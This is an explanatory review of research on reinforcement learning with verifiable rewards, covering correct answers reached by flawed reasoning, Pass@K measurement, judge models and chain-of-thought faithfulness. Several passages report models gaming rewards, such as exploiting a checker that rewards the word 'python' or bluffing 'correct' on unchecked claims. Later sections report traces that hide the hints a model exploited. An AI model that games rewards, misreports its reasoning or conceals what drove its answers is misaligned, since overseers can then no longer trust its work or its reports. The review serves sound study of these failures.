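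In the 100-rollout example, the result depends on how many methods there are. If all 27 sound solutions with right answers use the same method, that method is the most common and the flawed positives disappear. But if the 27 are split among three methods with 9 rollouts each, and all 14 flawed positives use one shortcut, the shortcut eventually displaces all three.

Sound reasoning can become less likely as early as the first update. Suppose the 14 flawed positives share one shortcut and each of the other 86 rollouts uses a different method. The update increases the shortcut's probability so much that the total probability of sound reasoning falls, even though sound reasoning still has an average advantage of +1.00. The theorem holds for advantages, but concluding that sound reasoning becomes more common also requires an assumption about how an update turns advantages into probabilities,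 which pure reweighting satisfies but this model does not.

Neither describes a real network exactly. The model of competing methods treats each method as a separate entry in a table, but methods in a network share words and parameters. The experiments tested the effect of J but did not test the prediction that one method takes over.

According to Gupta and Joshi, a theory of this kind exists for random errors but not for errors that a model can learn to trigger. The experiments they review suggest that the difference between the two kinds of error is large. In one set of arithmetic tasks, a model trained with a checker that also rewarded the word "python" answered only 0.6% of problems correctly, compared with 85.6% under a clean check. When the checker wrongly rewarded responses that opened with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. A false reward given only half the time did no such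 harm, because the model could get more reward by answering correctly.

Those tricks led to wrong answers, so anyone measuring true accuracy would have noticed them. But a flawed positive has the right answer, so its flaw would not lower accuracy on the training questions.

### Shortcuts that fail on other questions

A network uses the same parameters for every question, which is the main reason to expect something better than pure reweighting. Crossing out digits gives the wrong answer on 36/64, so the update on that question makes the method less likely there. Because the two solutions look so similar, the method probably becomes less likely on 16/64 too.

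A small calculation shows when the penalties should win. Suppose the model's average accuracy is μ on every question, and a shortcut gives the right answer on a fraction f of them. Its average advantage over all the questions is

$$f\cdot\frac{1-\mu}{\sigma} - (1-f)\cdot\frac{\mu}{\sigma} = \frac{f-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Training therefore reinforces the shortcut only while it is right more often than the model's average rollout. A shortcut that works on 30% of questions becomes more common when the model's accuracy is 20% and less common once accuracy reaches 41%. As the model improves, shortcuts that once raised its accuracy begin to lower it, even though the reward stays the same. This is a good reason to think β could fall.

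The penalties are weaker when some questions are much harder than others. A shortcut that produces the only right answer among 16 rollouts gets +3.87, while a shortcut that fails on a question that half the rollouts get right gets −1, so one success on the hard question outweighs three failures on the easier one. If every rollout fails on a question, the shortcut gets no penalty.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, measured how much an update on one kind of question changes a model's behaviour on another. In their coding task, a model decides whether a Python function is correct or buggy. If it answers "buggy", it earns a reward only if it gives an input on which the function fails. If it answers "correct", it earns a fixed reward without any check. Answering "correct" for a buggy function is a bluff, and rewarding that answer for correct functions also encourages the model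 to bluff.

At one setting of the rewards, a 3-billion-parameter coding model identified only 26% of held-out buggy programs after 10 steps of training on both correct and buggy programs. When training used only buggy programs, it identified 92%. But by step 30, the model trained only on buggy programs called none of the correct programs correct, compared with 80% before training. Each figure comes from a single run.

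What a model learns on one question can therefore change how it answers others within a few steps. Rewards and penalties for a shortcut both spread this way. Whether the model keeps crossing out digits depends on the mix of fractions in the training set and how often the method earns a reward across them. The theorem does not determine the outcome. Wen and colleagues say that their framework covers the training questions and does not guarantee generalisation beyond them.

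### Shortcuts that keep paying

Penalties from other questions do little to reduce the use of a shortcut when it works on most of the training set, or when the model can distinguish the questions where it works from those where it fails.

Guessing is more likely to be rewarded when a question has few possible answers. Blind guessing on four-option questions is right 25% of the time, so training favours it if the model's average rollout is right less often than that. On questions with a free numerical answer, guessing a plausible value or extending a pattern from a few small cases may still be right often enough for training to favour it.

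Memorised answers are a problem for a different reason. A model can learn to recall the answer when it recognises a question and to work it out otherwise. Training then never penalises recall for failing on unfamiliar questions, because the model does not use it there. Some models have clearly memorised benchmark problems. Gupta and Joshi report a test that gave models the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a widely used set of 500 problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The test measured memory of the problem text, so it is only indirect evidence that models have memorised the answers.

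Other shortcuts work across the whole training distribution. In Gupta and Joshi, models had to find a general rule that explains a set of labelled cases, but the checker tested only the labels. Models trained with this checker learned to list each case's label without finding a rule, and one model did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

Leaving out a proof is a similar flaw. In the problem about the largest C for which a + b ≥ C√(ab), setting a = b = 1 gives the right answer without a proof. If every training question asks only for a final answer, a model that omits the proof loses no reward when the convenient case gives the right value. It also does less work and has fewer chances to make a mistake that spoils the answer. Training penalizes crossing out digits through fractions such as 36/64, where the method fails. It can penalize a missing proof only through problems where the convenient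 case is misleading, and Sheng and colleagues' results on inequalities suggest that the convenient case gives the right answer in many problems.

The theorem also fails if β is at least α. When the two are equal, both average advantages are zero, and when β is higher, training favours flawed reasoning. Wen and colleagues acknowledge this exception. A model may have picked up wrong biases in pretraining that happen to give right answers, and training could then reinforce them. They suggest that human feedback, or learning from solutions the model did not write itself, might help.

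This should be unusual for flawed reasoning as a whole, which includes every failed attempt as well as the lucky ones, but it can happen much more easily for a particular shortcut. α also makes sound reasoning look safer than it is, because a careful attempt that goes wrong in the middle counts as flawed and is left out. The success rate of all careful attempts, which is what matters when the model starts a solution, can be far lower than α.

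The theory in *Honesty Is a Race* is about this choice. An honest attempt earns r if it succeeds, which happens with probability p (here the success rate of attempts, not the share of sound rollouts), and a bluff always earns b. Leaving aside the influence of other questions, an update favours the attempt when

$$\frac{p\,r}{b} > 1$$

Bottman and Oblomkov describe this as the rule about the sign of J, with the reward for an unchecked claim replacing the false positive. The influence of other questions adds a term κ to the right-hand side, and κ falls during training as the model's answers to those questions stabilize.

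In mathematics, a careful attempt and a shortcut both earn 1 for a right answer. If the careful attempt succeeds 90% of the time and the shortcut always works on that question, the ratio of their expected rewards is 0.9 and the update favours the shortcut.

In the experiments, the bluff's reward was fixed in advance, whereas a mathematical shortcut is rewarded on only some questions. Bottman and Oblomkov also left out the division by the standard deviation, which changes the threshold, and their models had at most 3.8 billion parameters. Their exact thresholds should not carry over to mathematics, but the comparison of expected rewards does.

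They also found that the starting ratio does not always decide the result, because honest attempts can improve with practice. On a logic task that started at a ratio of 0.95, all four runs first moved towards bluffing and then recovered. After 160 steps, they gave honest answers on 68% to 85% of the questions where bluffing was possible. In four control runs, the reward for an honest attempt was random, with the same average at the start, so better attempts earned nothing extra. All four collapsed into bluffing. On a harder version of the task, at a ratio of 0.92, none of the three runs with a real check had recovered fully after 160 steps.

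Sound reasoning could overtake a mathematical shortcut in the same way, if it improves before the model stops trying it. On a question where the shortcut always gives the right answer, sound reasoning can at best match its success rate, so any pressure against the shortcut has to come from other questions.

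## What training runs show

Two teams have measured how the share of correct answers reached through flawed reasoning changes during training. Wen and colleagues found that this share fell from the first training steps, while Ding and colleagues found that it hardly changed.

Both teams trained on the set of about 17,000 mathematics questions released with DAPO, an open training recipe that modifies GRPO. Wen and colleagues also followed the recipe, starting from Qwen2.5-32B, a general-purpose base model. After more than two weeks on 32 processors, their model answered about 44% of AIME 2024 problems correctly on the first attempt, below the 50% that DAPO's creators had reported.

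A question counted as easy if at least one of 64 answers sampled before training was right, and as hard otherwise. During training, an 8-billion-parameter judge model checked the reasoning behind the right answers. The fraction of right answers with sound reasoning, calculated for each question and then averaged over questions, rose slowly throughout training on both easy and hard questions. On hard questions, accuracy rose faster than this fraction. On most easy questions, accuracy was close to 100% after 180 steps, but a substantial fraction of the solutions still had flawed reasoning.

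If training only reweighted what the model already wrote, the sound fraction for each question would not change. The rise on easy questions is therefore evidence that training did something more. The rise on hard questions is weaker evidence, because the average includes a hard question only once the model has answered it correctly, so the set of questions being averaged keeps changing.

Ding and colleagues first tested three models they had not trained, using a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to judge the reasoning. It found flaws in the reasoning behind 20% to 40% of the correct answers. They then trained one of the three, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Its accuracy improved steadily, but the share of its correct answers with flawed reasoning stayed near 30%.

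Ding and colleagues expected flawed positives to decline during training, but no decline appeared in the real training run. Their expectation came from a simulation in which they sorted questions by how often a model answered them correctly, treating low accuracy as an early stage of learning and high accuracy as a late one. Flawed positives were common at low accuracy and much rarer at high accuracy, so the researchers called them stepping stones that a model leaves behind as it improves. But the low-accuracy questions were also harder, and flawed positives are more common on hard questions anyway, so the simulation can't separate the effect of learning from the effect of difficulty.

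### Why the two runs might disagree

Part of the disagreement could come from the averaging. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and training changes the results on each half as follows.

| Questions | Right answers, before → after | Flawed share of right answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Easy half | 80% → 95% | 20% → 15% |
| Hard half | 10% → 50% | 60% → 50% |

Reasoning improves in both halves. The fraction of correct answers with sound reasoning, averaged over questions as in Wen and colleagues' measure, rises from 60% to 67.5%. But when all correct answers are pooled, the share with flawed reasoning also rises, from 24% to 27%, because more of the correct answers now come from hard questions. Ding and colleagues describe their figure as a share of correct rollouts, which suggests they pooled them, so it could stay flat at 30% even if reasoning improved on every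 question.

The definitions also differ, and the difference could matter more as training goes on. Ding and colleagues' judge counts retracted errors as flaws, and a model that learns to catch its own mistakes will have more retracted errors in its traces. Wen and colleagues asked their judge whether the reasoning was valid and complete, and listed missing steps as a type of error. A model that learns to write out more of its working would improve by that standard even if its methods stayed the same.

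Judge errors alone are a less likely explanation, provided they stay constant. If the true share of flawed solutions fell from 30% to 20%, a judge that catches 80% of flawed solutions and passes 80% of sound ones would still show a fall, from 38% to 32%. The measured share would stay flat only if the judge became effectively stricter during training, for instance because longer traces gave it more to flag.

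The starting models may also have behaved differently. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which is specialised for mathematics, has memorised the text of many benchmark problems. If it has also memorised the answers to some training questions, it would keep earning rewards by recalling them, without a valid derivation. Qwen2.5-32B could have the same problem, though, and neither team tested for it.

A common protocol would have to keep the questions fixed, group them by the base model's accuracy, and report the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning, both averaged over questions and pooled. It would need separate rules for retracted errors and missing steps. Most importantly, people would have to label solutions from early and late checkpoints, since a judge's error rates may change during training. To distinguish a 30% share from a 20% share with 80% power, they would need to label about 290 correct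 answers from each checkpoint, or more if several came from the same question.

*Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025) gives some support to the more favourable result. On causal-reasoning problems, RLVR reduced both calculation and abstract-reasoning errors in the traces, as judged by OpenAI's o4-mini. It did little when the base model's reasoning was too poor to begin with. But fewer errors per trace need not reduce the share of correct answers that rest on flawed reasoning, because the model also reaches more correct answers, including on problems where its reasoning is still incomplete.

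### A training run with an exact checker

A judge model is unnecessary if a program can check every step. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) used such a task, training small networks of about 380 million parameters to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The training traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm that keeps a list of cells to explore and repeatedly picks the most promising one. Each line records one operation, such as adding a cell to the list or marking it as explored, with the cell's coordinates and costs.

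The checker replays the operations and rejects the trace if any of them is illegal, such as exploring a wall or closing a cell that isn't on the list. It also rejects the trace if the search leads to a different path from the model's answer. A correct path after a rejected trace is a flawed positive, and the checker's rules define exactly what counts as a flaw.

After this first stage, Valmeekam and colleagues trained the models further with GRPO. The table shows a model first trained on mazes with randomly placed walls, before and after 140 steps of GRPO. The last column is the product of the two before it.

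| Test mazes | Correct paths | Valid traces among correct paths | Correct path with valid trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walls, as in training | 56.2% → 89.1% | 81.1% → 43.4% | 45.6% → 38.7% |
| Drunkard's walk | 62.1% → 91.2% | 85.2% → 45.7% | 52.9% → 41.7% |
| Kruskal | 44.6% → 68.8% | 93.0% → 49.9% | 41.5% → 34.3% |
| Wilson | 40.8% → 63.7% | 89.0% → 52.1% | 36.3% → 33.2% |
| Depth-first | 19.9% → 27.9% | 85.4% → 50.5% | 17.0% → 14.1% |

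On every type of maze, the model found more correct paths, but the number it found by a valid search fell. This is worse than pure reweighting would predict.

The result also bears on the theorem that GRPO favours sound reasoning whenever it is right more often than flawed reasoning. If every valid trace ends in a correct path, as the checker's rules imply, that condition held. On mazes like those in training, sound reasoning was right 100% of the time at the start and flawed reasoning about 20%. Yet sound reasoning became less common, and the success rate of flawed reasoning rose to about 82%, although Wen and colleagues had expected it to fall. The test mazes were new to the model, so this doesn't contradict the theorem's claim about advantages on training questions. But it shows that a positive average advantage doesn't guarantee that sound reasoning will become more common.

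A second model, trained on Wilson mazes, did not deteriorate. On new Wilson mazes, its rate of correct paths rose from 79.9% to 89.6%, and the share with valid traces from 97.1% to 98.2%. This model started with very few flawed positives for training to reinforce.

The checker is very strict, so the fall in validity may reflect small slips more than a new way of solving mazes. If a trace has 500 operations and errors are independent, an error rate of 0.042% per operation would leave 81% of traces valid, and a rate of 0.167% would leave 43%. Slips that do not affect the path do not lower the reward, so training does little to discourage them.

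### How repeated sampling hides flawed reasoning

Researchers often let a model try a question many times and count it as solved if any attempt succeeds. Pass@K is the probability that at least one of K sampled solutions has the right answer. To estimate it for one question, they draw G samples, where G is at least K, and count the C right answers. CoT-Pass@K, which Wen and colleagues introduced, replaces C with D, the number of samples in which both the answer and the reasoning are correct:

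$$\text{Pass@}K = 1-\frac{\binom{G-C}{K}}{\binom{G}{K}} \qquad\qquad \text{CoT-Pass@}K = 1-\frac{\binom{G-D}{K}}{\binom{G}{K}}$$

Each fraction is the share of all possible selections of K samples that contain no success. The benchmark score is the average over questions.

Of the 16 rollouts for 16/64, three reach 1/4 by division and one by crossing out the sixes. Pass@8, which counts the flawed solution, is 96%, and CoT-Pass@8, which excludes it, is 90%, so counting it makes little difference. But if the flawed solution were the only one to reach 1/4, Pass@8 would be 50% and CoT-Pass@8 would be zero.

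The gap matters most when K is large. A blind guess at an AIME answer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, but the chance of at least one right answer in 1,024 guesses is 1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴, or 64%. A model with a shortcut that works on 1% of attempts would almost certainly succeed within 1,024, even if it never produced a sound solution.

A model that spreads its guesses over many answers has more chances to be right by luck than one that keeps repeating the same answer. Training with GRPO tends to reduce this variety. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, Yang (2026) trained four versions of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO and drew 256 samples per question. The base model averaged 18.2 different answers per question, while the trained versions averaged between 4.0 and 4.4. A comparison at large K (many samples per question) can therefore favour the base model even if it reasons no better.

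### Does the base model catch up?

This problem is central to a dispute about whether RLVR teaches models anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared trained models with their base models. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each (K = 1), but the base models overtook them once K reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a benchmark of scientific and mathematical problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at K = 128. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base models can already produce the reasoning that trained models use, and that training makes this reasoning more likely while narrowing the range of problems a model can solve.

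Wen and colleagues object that many of the base model's late successes are flawed positives. One of their examples is an AIME 2024 problem in which each vertex of a regular octagon is randomly coloured red or blue. The task is to find the probability that some rotation moves every blue vertex to a position that was red. The base model counts the colourings that work for each number of blue vertices. For two, three and four blue vertices, it gets 20, 40 and 46 instead of 28, 56 and 22. Both sets add up to 106, so the final answer is still right. The exact cancellation suggests that the model may have remembered the answer, but it could also be one lucky attempt among many.

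They repeated the comparison using Qwen2.5-32B and the version of it that DAPO's creators had trained. By ordinary Pass@K, the base model caught up as before. By CoT-Pass@K, which also requires the reasoning to be correct, the trained model was ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every K up to 1,024. The gap was especially large on AIME 2025, which came out too late to be in the base model's training data.

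The new measure showed little difference between the base and trained models on two other benchmarks, MATH-500 and AMC 2023, where the base model solved most problems soundly within a few attempts. On Minerva, the trained model showed no improvement. Wen and colleagues suggest that the training did not carry over because Minerva includes many physics problems and free-form answers, while DAPO's questions were all mathematics with whole-number answers.

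Even the AIME result does not prove that the trained model's reasoning was new. If a base model writes a sound solution once in 10,000 attempts, 1,024 attempts have only about a 10% chance of including one. A gap at K = 1,024 can show that sound solutions are rare in the base model, but not that they are absent. This difference may hardly matter to someone using the model, but it matters a great deal for Yue and colleagues' claim about where the reasoning comes from.

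The AIME is also a small benchmark. Each year has 30 problems, so a single problem moves the score by 3.3 points.

### How far the judge can settle it

The AIME comparison depends on DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a small model that judged a huge number of solutions. Wen and colleagues ran it three times on each solution and reported results under three rules, requiring one, two or all three verdicts to be favourable. The trained model still scored highly under the strictest rule.

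Their main evidence for the judge is a set of difficult cases that they checked by hand. They report that at least one of the three rules classified each case correctly. This is a weaker test than it sounds, because whenever the verdicts disagree, the most lenient rule accepts the solution and the strictest rejects it, so one of them must be right. The result shows only that the three rules were never all wrong on the same case.

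The judge's errors, like lucky guesses, have more effect when K is large. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 50 of 1,024 attempts, each time through flawed reasoning. A judge that wrongly accepts 5% of flawed solutions has a 92% chance of accepting at least one of the 50, if its errors are independent. These errors probably help the base model, in which case the true gap is larger than the measured one.

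Wrong rejections help the trained model instead. If the base model has one sound solution and the trained model has 50, a judge that wrongly rejects 20% of sound solutions will deny the base model credit one time in five, while the trained model will almost certainly keep its credit. The base model could lose credit even more often because it sometimes writes short solutions, and the judge is instructed to count missing steps as errors. Without measured error rates for both models' solutions, it is hard to say whether wrong rejections have a stronger effect than wrong acceptances.

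For questions that a model answered correctly in fewer than 5% of its attempts, Yue and colleagues had already checked by hand whether at least one of the right answers had a correct trace. This is close to a manual version of CoT-Pass@K on the hardest questions the model could solve.

| Questions | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| AIME 2024 | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

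They left out a seventh AIME question for the base model because the model skipped steps, which made its solution ambiguous. The check does not support the idea that nearly all of a base model's rare successes are luck. But six AIME questions per model are too few to rule out the gap that Wen and colleagues found with a different trained model.

Yue and colleagues also found that base models overtook trained ones in programming, where it is almost impossible to guess a program that passes every test. Weak tests can still accept wrong programs, but lucky numerical answers cannot explain this result. If the result holds up, flawed positives can explain only part of why base models catch up.

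### A statistical re-test in 2026

Yang asked whether the base models had really overtaken the trained ones. Researchers had mostly judged this by whether the two models' curves crossed. But estimates at neighbouring values of K reuse the same samples, so one unlucky set of questions can push the difference between the curves below zero across a whole range of K. Yang's test requires clear evidence that the trained model is ahead at some small K and behind at some larger one.

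Yang tested whether nine public RLVR models fall behind their base models as the number of samples grows, with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per response. Only one result was statistically significant, narrowly, and it was no longer significant after a correction for the number of tests. Four of the nine were models that Yue and colleagues had used. All four visibly fell behind their base models somewhere between 25 and 74 samples, but three of these results could have been chance, and the fourth was the narrowly significant one.

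The token limit affected the result, because an unfinished solution counts as wrong and base models reached the limit more often than trained models. When DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, was compared with its base model on the same 1,000 problems, there was no crossing with a limit of 8,000 tokens, an uncertain one with 16,000 and a clear one with 32,000. The 8,000-token limit cut off 31% of the base model's responses and 12% of the trained model's.

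On 1,060 new competition problems with a limit of 32,000 tokens, two trained models with 1.5 billion parameters were each well ahead of their base model at K = 1 but about 2 points behind at K = 128. Two models with 7 billion parameters did not clearly fall behind. In a further test with 3,000 problems, the four versions that Yang trained with GRPO fell below their base model at around 200 samples. They were still behind at 4,096 samples, but only by 10 to 17 problems, and the crossing met Yang's full standard for only one of them.

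A few problems account for the losses. The base model solved each of two AIME 2024 problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, one of the 1.5-billion-parameter models solved one problem in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. Across the pair, the success rate per attempt rose from 11% to 41%, but the number of problems solved within 128 attempts fell from two to one. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly attributes such losses to RLVR raising success rates on some problems towards 100% while lowering them on others. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) identifies the problems at risk as those that a base model solves unreliably but can still solve with repeated attempts.

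In Yang's main test, each of the two smaller models failed to solve 33 problems that the base model had solved at least once. The crossing disappeared when these problems were excluded. The trained models usually finished their solutions to these problems but kept giving the same wrong answer.

Yang scored only final answers, so the test does not show how many of the 33 lost problems the base model had solved soundly. The trained models also solved 11 or 12 problems that the base model never did, which left a net deficit of 21 or 22. That deficit would vanish if about two thirds of the base model's successes on the lost problems were lucky and the trained models' gains were all sound. Two thirds is a high proportion, but it is possible because flawed positives are most common where right answers are rare.

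In at least one of the problems lost after training, the base model's correct answers seem to have come from good reasoning. On this olympiad problem, the base model sometimes reached the right answer, 179/250, by allowing for an overlap between regions. The trained model also identified the overlap in its trace but then went back to a simpler calculation, and 125 of its 128 attempts ended in 89/125. Applying a well-tested judge to these lost problems would make the dispute between Yue and Wen easier to settle, because their accounts make different predictions about them.

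### Training on flawed and irrelevant traces

Researchers can also test whether valid steps matter for accuracy by deliberately putting invalid ones into the training traces. In *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3-4B problems with the first step of a solution already written by GPT-4o-mini. Each first step contained a single error, either in a calculation or in the reasoning. Qwen3-4B then continued the solution, and its reward depended only on the final answer.

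They trained on 500 problems for 150 steps and tested each version on 100 ordinary problems and 100 with a flawed opening.

| Training | Ordinary problems | Problems with a flawed opening |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 20% |
| Ordinary problems only | 41% | 19% |
| With calculation errors | 37% | 21% |
| With reasoning errors | 38% | 23% |
| With both kinds of error | 41% | 24% |

Training with both kinds of error gave the best result on problems with flawed openings, and it does not seem to have lowered the score on ordinary problems. But each score has a standard error of 4 or 5 points. On problems with flawed openings, the 5-point advantage over ordinary training (24% against 19%) is smaller than the standard error of the difference, which is about 6 points if the samples are treated as independent. Amjith and colleagues acknowledge that the difference may not be real. Both methods scored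 41% on ordinary problems, but a true difference of 10 points in either direction would be compatible with those scores.

The experiment suggests that a model can learn from rewarded traces that contain a false step, but it is poor evidence that a model can be accurate without valid reasoning, because the model had to overcome the false step to get the reward. A trace that corrects a false opening and then solves the problem properly is sound. Amjith and colleagues did not score the reasoning, so nobody knows how many rewarded traces did this and how many ignored the error and reached the right answer some other way.

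Valmeekam and colleagues shuffled the correct A* traces for their mazes, so that each maze was paired with the trace of a search through a different maze. The traces had the right format, but their contents were useless for solving the mazes they were paired with. The researchers then trained new networks on the shuffled traces, each followed by the correct path for the maze it was paired with.

| Training data | Wilson mazes, model trained on Wilson | Random walls, model trained on random walls |
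|---|---|---|
| Correct path only | 10.0% | – |
| Matching trace and correct path | 79.9% | 56.2% |
| Shuffled trace and correct path | 83.3% | 89.1% |

The model trained on shuffled traces never wrote a valid trace for the maze it was solving, yet it found slightly more correct paths on Wilson mazes and far more on mazes with random walls. Further training with GRPO raised its accuracy on Wilson mazes to 99.5%, but it still produced no valid traces. So accuracy in this task does not require valid steps, although having a trace at all made an enormous difference on Wilson mazes.

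The consistency of the traces may explain part of this. When Valmeekam and colleagues shuffled only some of the traces in a smaller dataset, accuracy first fell and then recovered as the proportion of shuffled traces grew. With a mixture, the model has to learn from traces that only sometimes match the maze. If every trace is irrelevant, the model can learn to write one in the right format and work out the path separately.

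They report broadly similar results after fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, a pretrained model, so the effect is not confined to tiny networks trained from scratch. But both experiments supplied the correct path with every shuffled trace, so the models could learn to find the path without using the trace. A network may work out a path through a 30 × 30 maze internally, whereas a long mathematical problem may require it to write out intermediate results. To show that accuracy in mathematics is equally independent of the steps, researchers would need to run the same experiment on problems too long for the network to solve internally.

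## Whether the written reasoning produced the answer

Valmeekam and colleagues' networks found correct paths through mazes after writing traces that belonged to different mazes. The traces gave no valid argument for the paths, so the networks must have found them some other way. A trace's validity is therefore separate from whether the model used it to get the answer. For 16/64, there are four combinations of validity and use.

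| | The answer came from the trace | The answer did not come from the trace |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid trace** | The model divides both numbers by 16 and gets 1/4 | The model remembers 1/4, then writes out the division by 16 |
| **Flawed trace** | The model crosses out the sixes and gets 1/4 | The model remembers 1/4, then subtracts 15 from 16 and 60 from 64 to arrive at it |

All four solutions earn the same outcome reward. An annotator can separate the valid traces from the flawed ones by checking the steps, but this does not show whether the model used those steps to reach its answer, since the two valid traces could be identical word for word.

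The traces in the right-hand column are post-hoc rationalizations, meaning arguments for an answer the model had already reached by other means. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) distinguishes these from "spurious reasoning chains", whose steps look coherent but have no real causal connection to the question or the answer. The shuffled maze traces fit the second description better because they contained no argument for the path.

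A written trace can be faithful even if it played no part in producing the answer, as long as it accurately describes the computation that did. For example, a network might divide by 16 internally, get 1/4, and then write out the same division.

### Cutting the trace short or changing a step

The most direct way to test whether a model uses its trace is to alter the trace. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using a 175-billion-parameter assistant model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They collected 100 traces per question, cut each one off after each sentence in turn, and made the model answer immediately from what remained. If the answer matches the one given with the full trace, the missing sentences did not change it.

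In a second test, the researchers put a mistake into one sentence of the model's reasoning trace and let the model continue from there. In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. In the original trace, the model multiplied the two percentages and got 7.2%. After the researchers changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%, so it had evidently used the trace.

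The last two columns of the table give the share of answers that changed, averaged over the places where the researchers cut the trace or inserted a mistake.

| Questions | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 68% | 71% | 12% | 21% |
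| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

The model relied heavily on its written reasoning in algebra but hardly at all in school science, where it could answer without it. On LogiQA, the reasoning often changed the answer but barely improved accuracy, so a model can depend on its reasoning without getting many more answers right.

Larger models relied less on their traces. On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model. In a separate addition test, reliance on the trace fell as the model grew and as the sums became easier.

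Both tests can mislead. If a model corrects the inserted mistake, the answer stays the same even though the model used the trace. A trace could also help for reasons unrelated to its argument, such as giving the network more computation before it answers or carrying information in its wording. Lanham and colleagues found no sign of either, since replacing the trace with rows of dots did not raise accuracy and paraphrasing it made little difference. But their model predates RLVR, so these results do not show what training on verifiable answers does.

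### Planting a hint

Researchers can also test whether the trace mentions a known influence on the answer. They ask a question with and without a hint, such as a note that an expert favours option B. If adding the hint changes the answer to B, a trace that doesn't mention the hint has left out part of the cause. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) justifies this test on the grounds that a model's full internal process is very hard to determine, but the researcher knows about the hint.

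The test goes back to Turpin and colleagues (2023). According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they found that such cues systematically changed models' answers without appearing in their traces. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) then tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. Young reports that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

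Chen and colleagues also measured how outcome-based reinforcement learning changes these rates. According to Young and a 2026 review, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, the rates improved modestly and then levelled off. When training led a model to exploit a hint for reward, the hint appeared in its traces less than 2% of the time. An outcome reward can therefore reinforce a shortcut that never appears in the text, and an annotator who checks every written step would not find it.

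Other evidence on training is mixed. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that RLVR can make a model's reasoning easier to monitor, but only with some training data, and without making the model depend more on its traces. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) studied models that process both images and text, and found that faithfulness often fell during training. That study used a judge model to assess whether the trace supported the answer, which is a different property from mentioning a hint.

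Young repeated the hint test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 multiple-choice questions and the same six kinds of hint. Individual models acknowledged between 39.7% and 89.9% of the hints that had changed their answers. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. The rates also depend on the method used to classify the traces. Three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so small differences between studies mean little.

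A cruder keyword count found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but in only 28.6% of the answer texts that followed. When a model's traces are hidden, as with o1 and o3, a reader of the published solution may therefore miss an influence that the trace mentions.

Young also cites a test by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If this holds more widely, flawed positives would be harder to detect, because a shortcut that leads to the right answer works like a helpful hint and may go unacknowledged.

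A trace that omits a hint may still have contributed to the answer. For example, a hint might direct the model to option B, but the model might settle on B only after writing out an argument for it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) makes this objection and adds a second test for traces that fail the hint test. The second test replaces the whole trace with three dots, keeps the hint, and asks the model for the answer again. If the answer changes, the trace had some effect. Failing the hint test therefore shows that the trace left out a cause of the answer, but it is not enough to put the trace in the right-hand column of the table.

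### Rationalizations without a planted hint

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for post-hoc rationalization in models' answers to ordinary questions. They asked 15 models pairs of questions such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", where exactly one answer should be yes. Each model answered every question ten times.

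Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India is further south than Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It wrote that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and correctly answered no. When asked whether the salt flat is further south than the river, it wrote that "south of" has no meaningful sense for places on different continents, and incorrectly answered no. In 200 attempts at each question, it answered no 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second.

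The first trace is a valid argument for the right answer. The model's tendency to answer no shows only in its response to the reversed question, and that tendency would have given the right answer to the first question without any reasoning about geography. The hemisphere argument may still have played a part, since the model answered no much more often when no was correct.

Arcuschin and colleagues flagged a pair of questions only if the model's accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points and its errors matched a general bias towards yes or no on questions of that type. They flagged 13.5% of the 4,834 pairs for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget.

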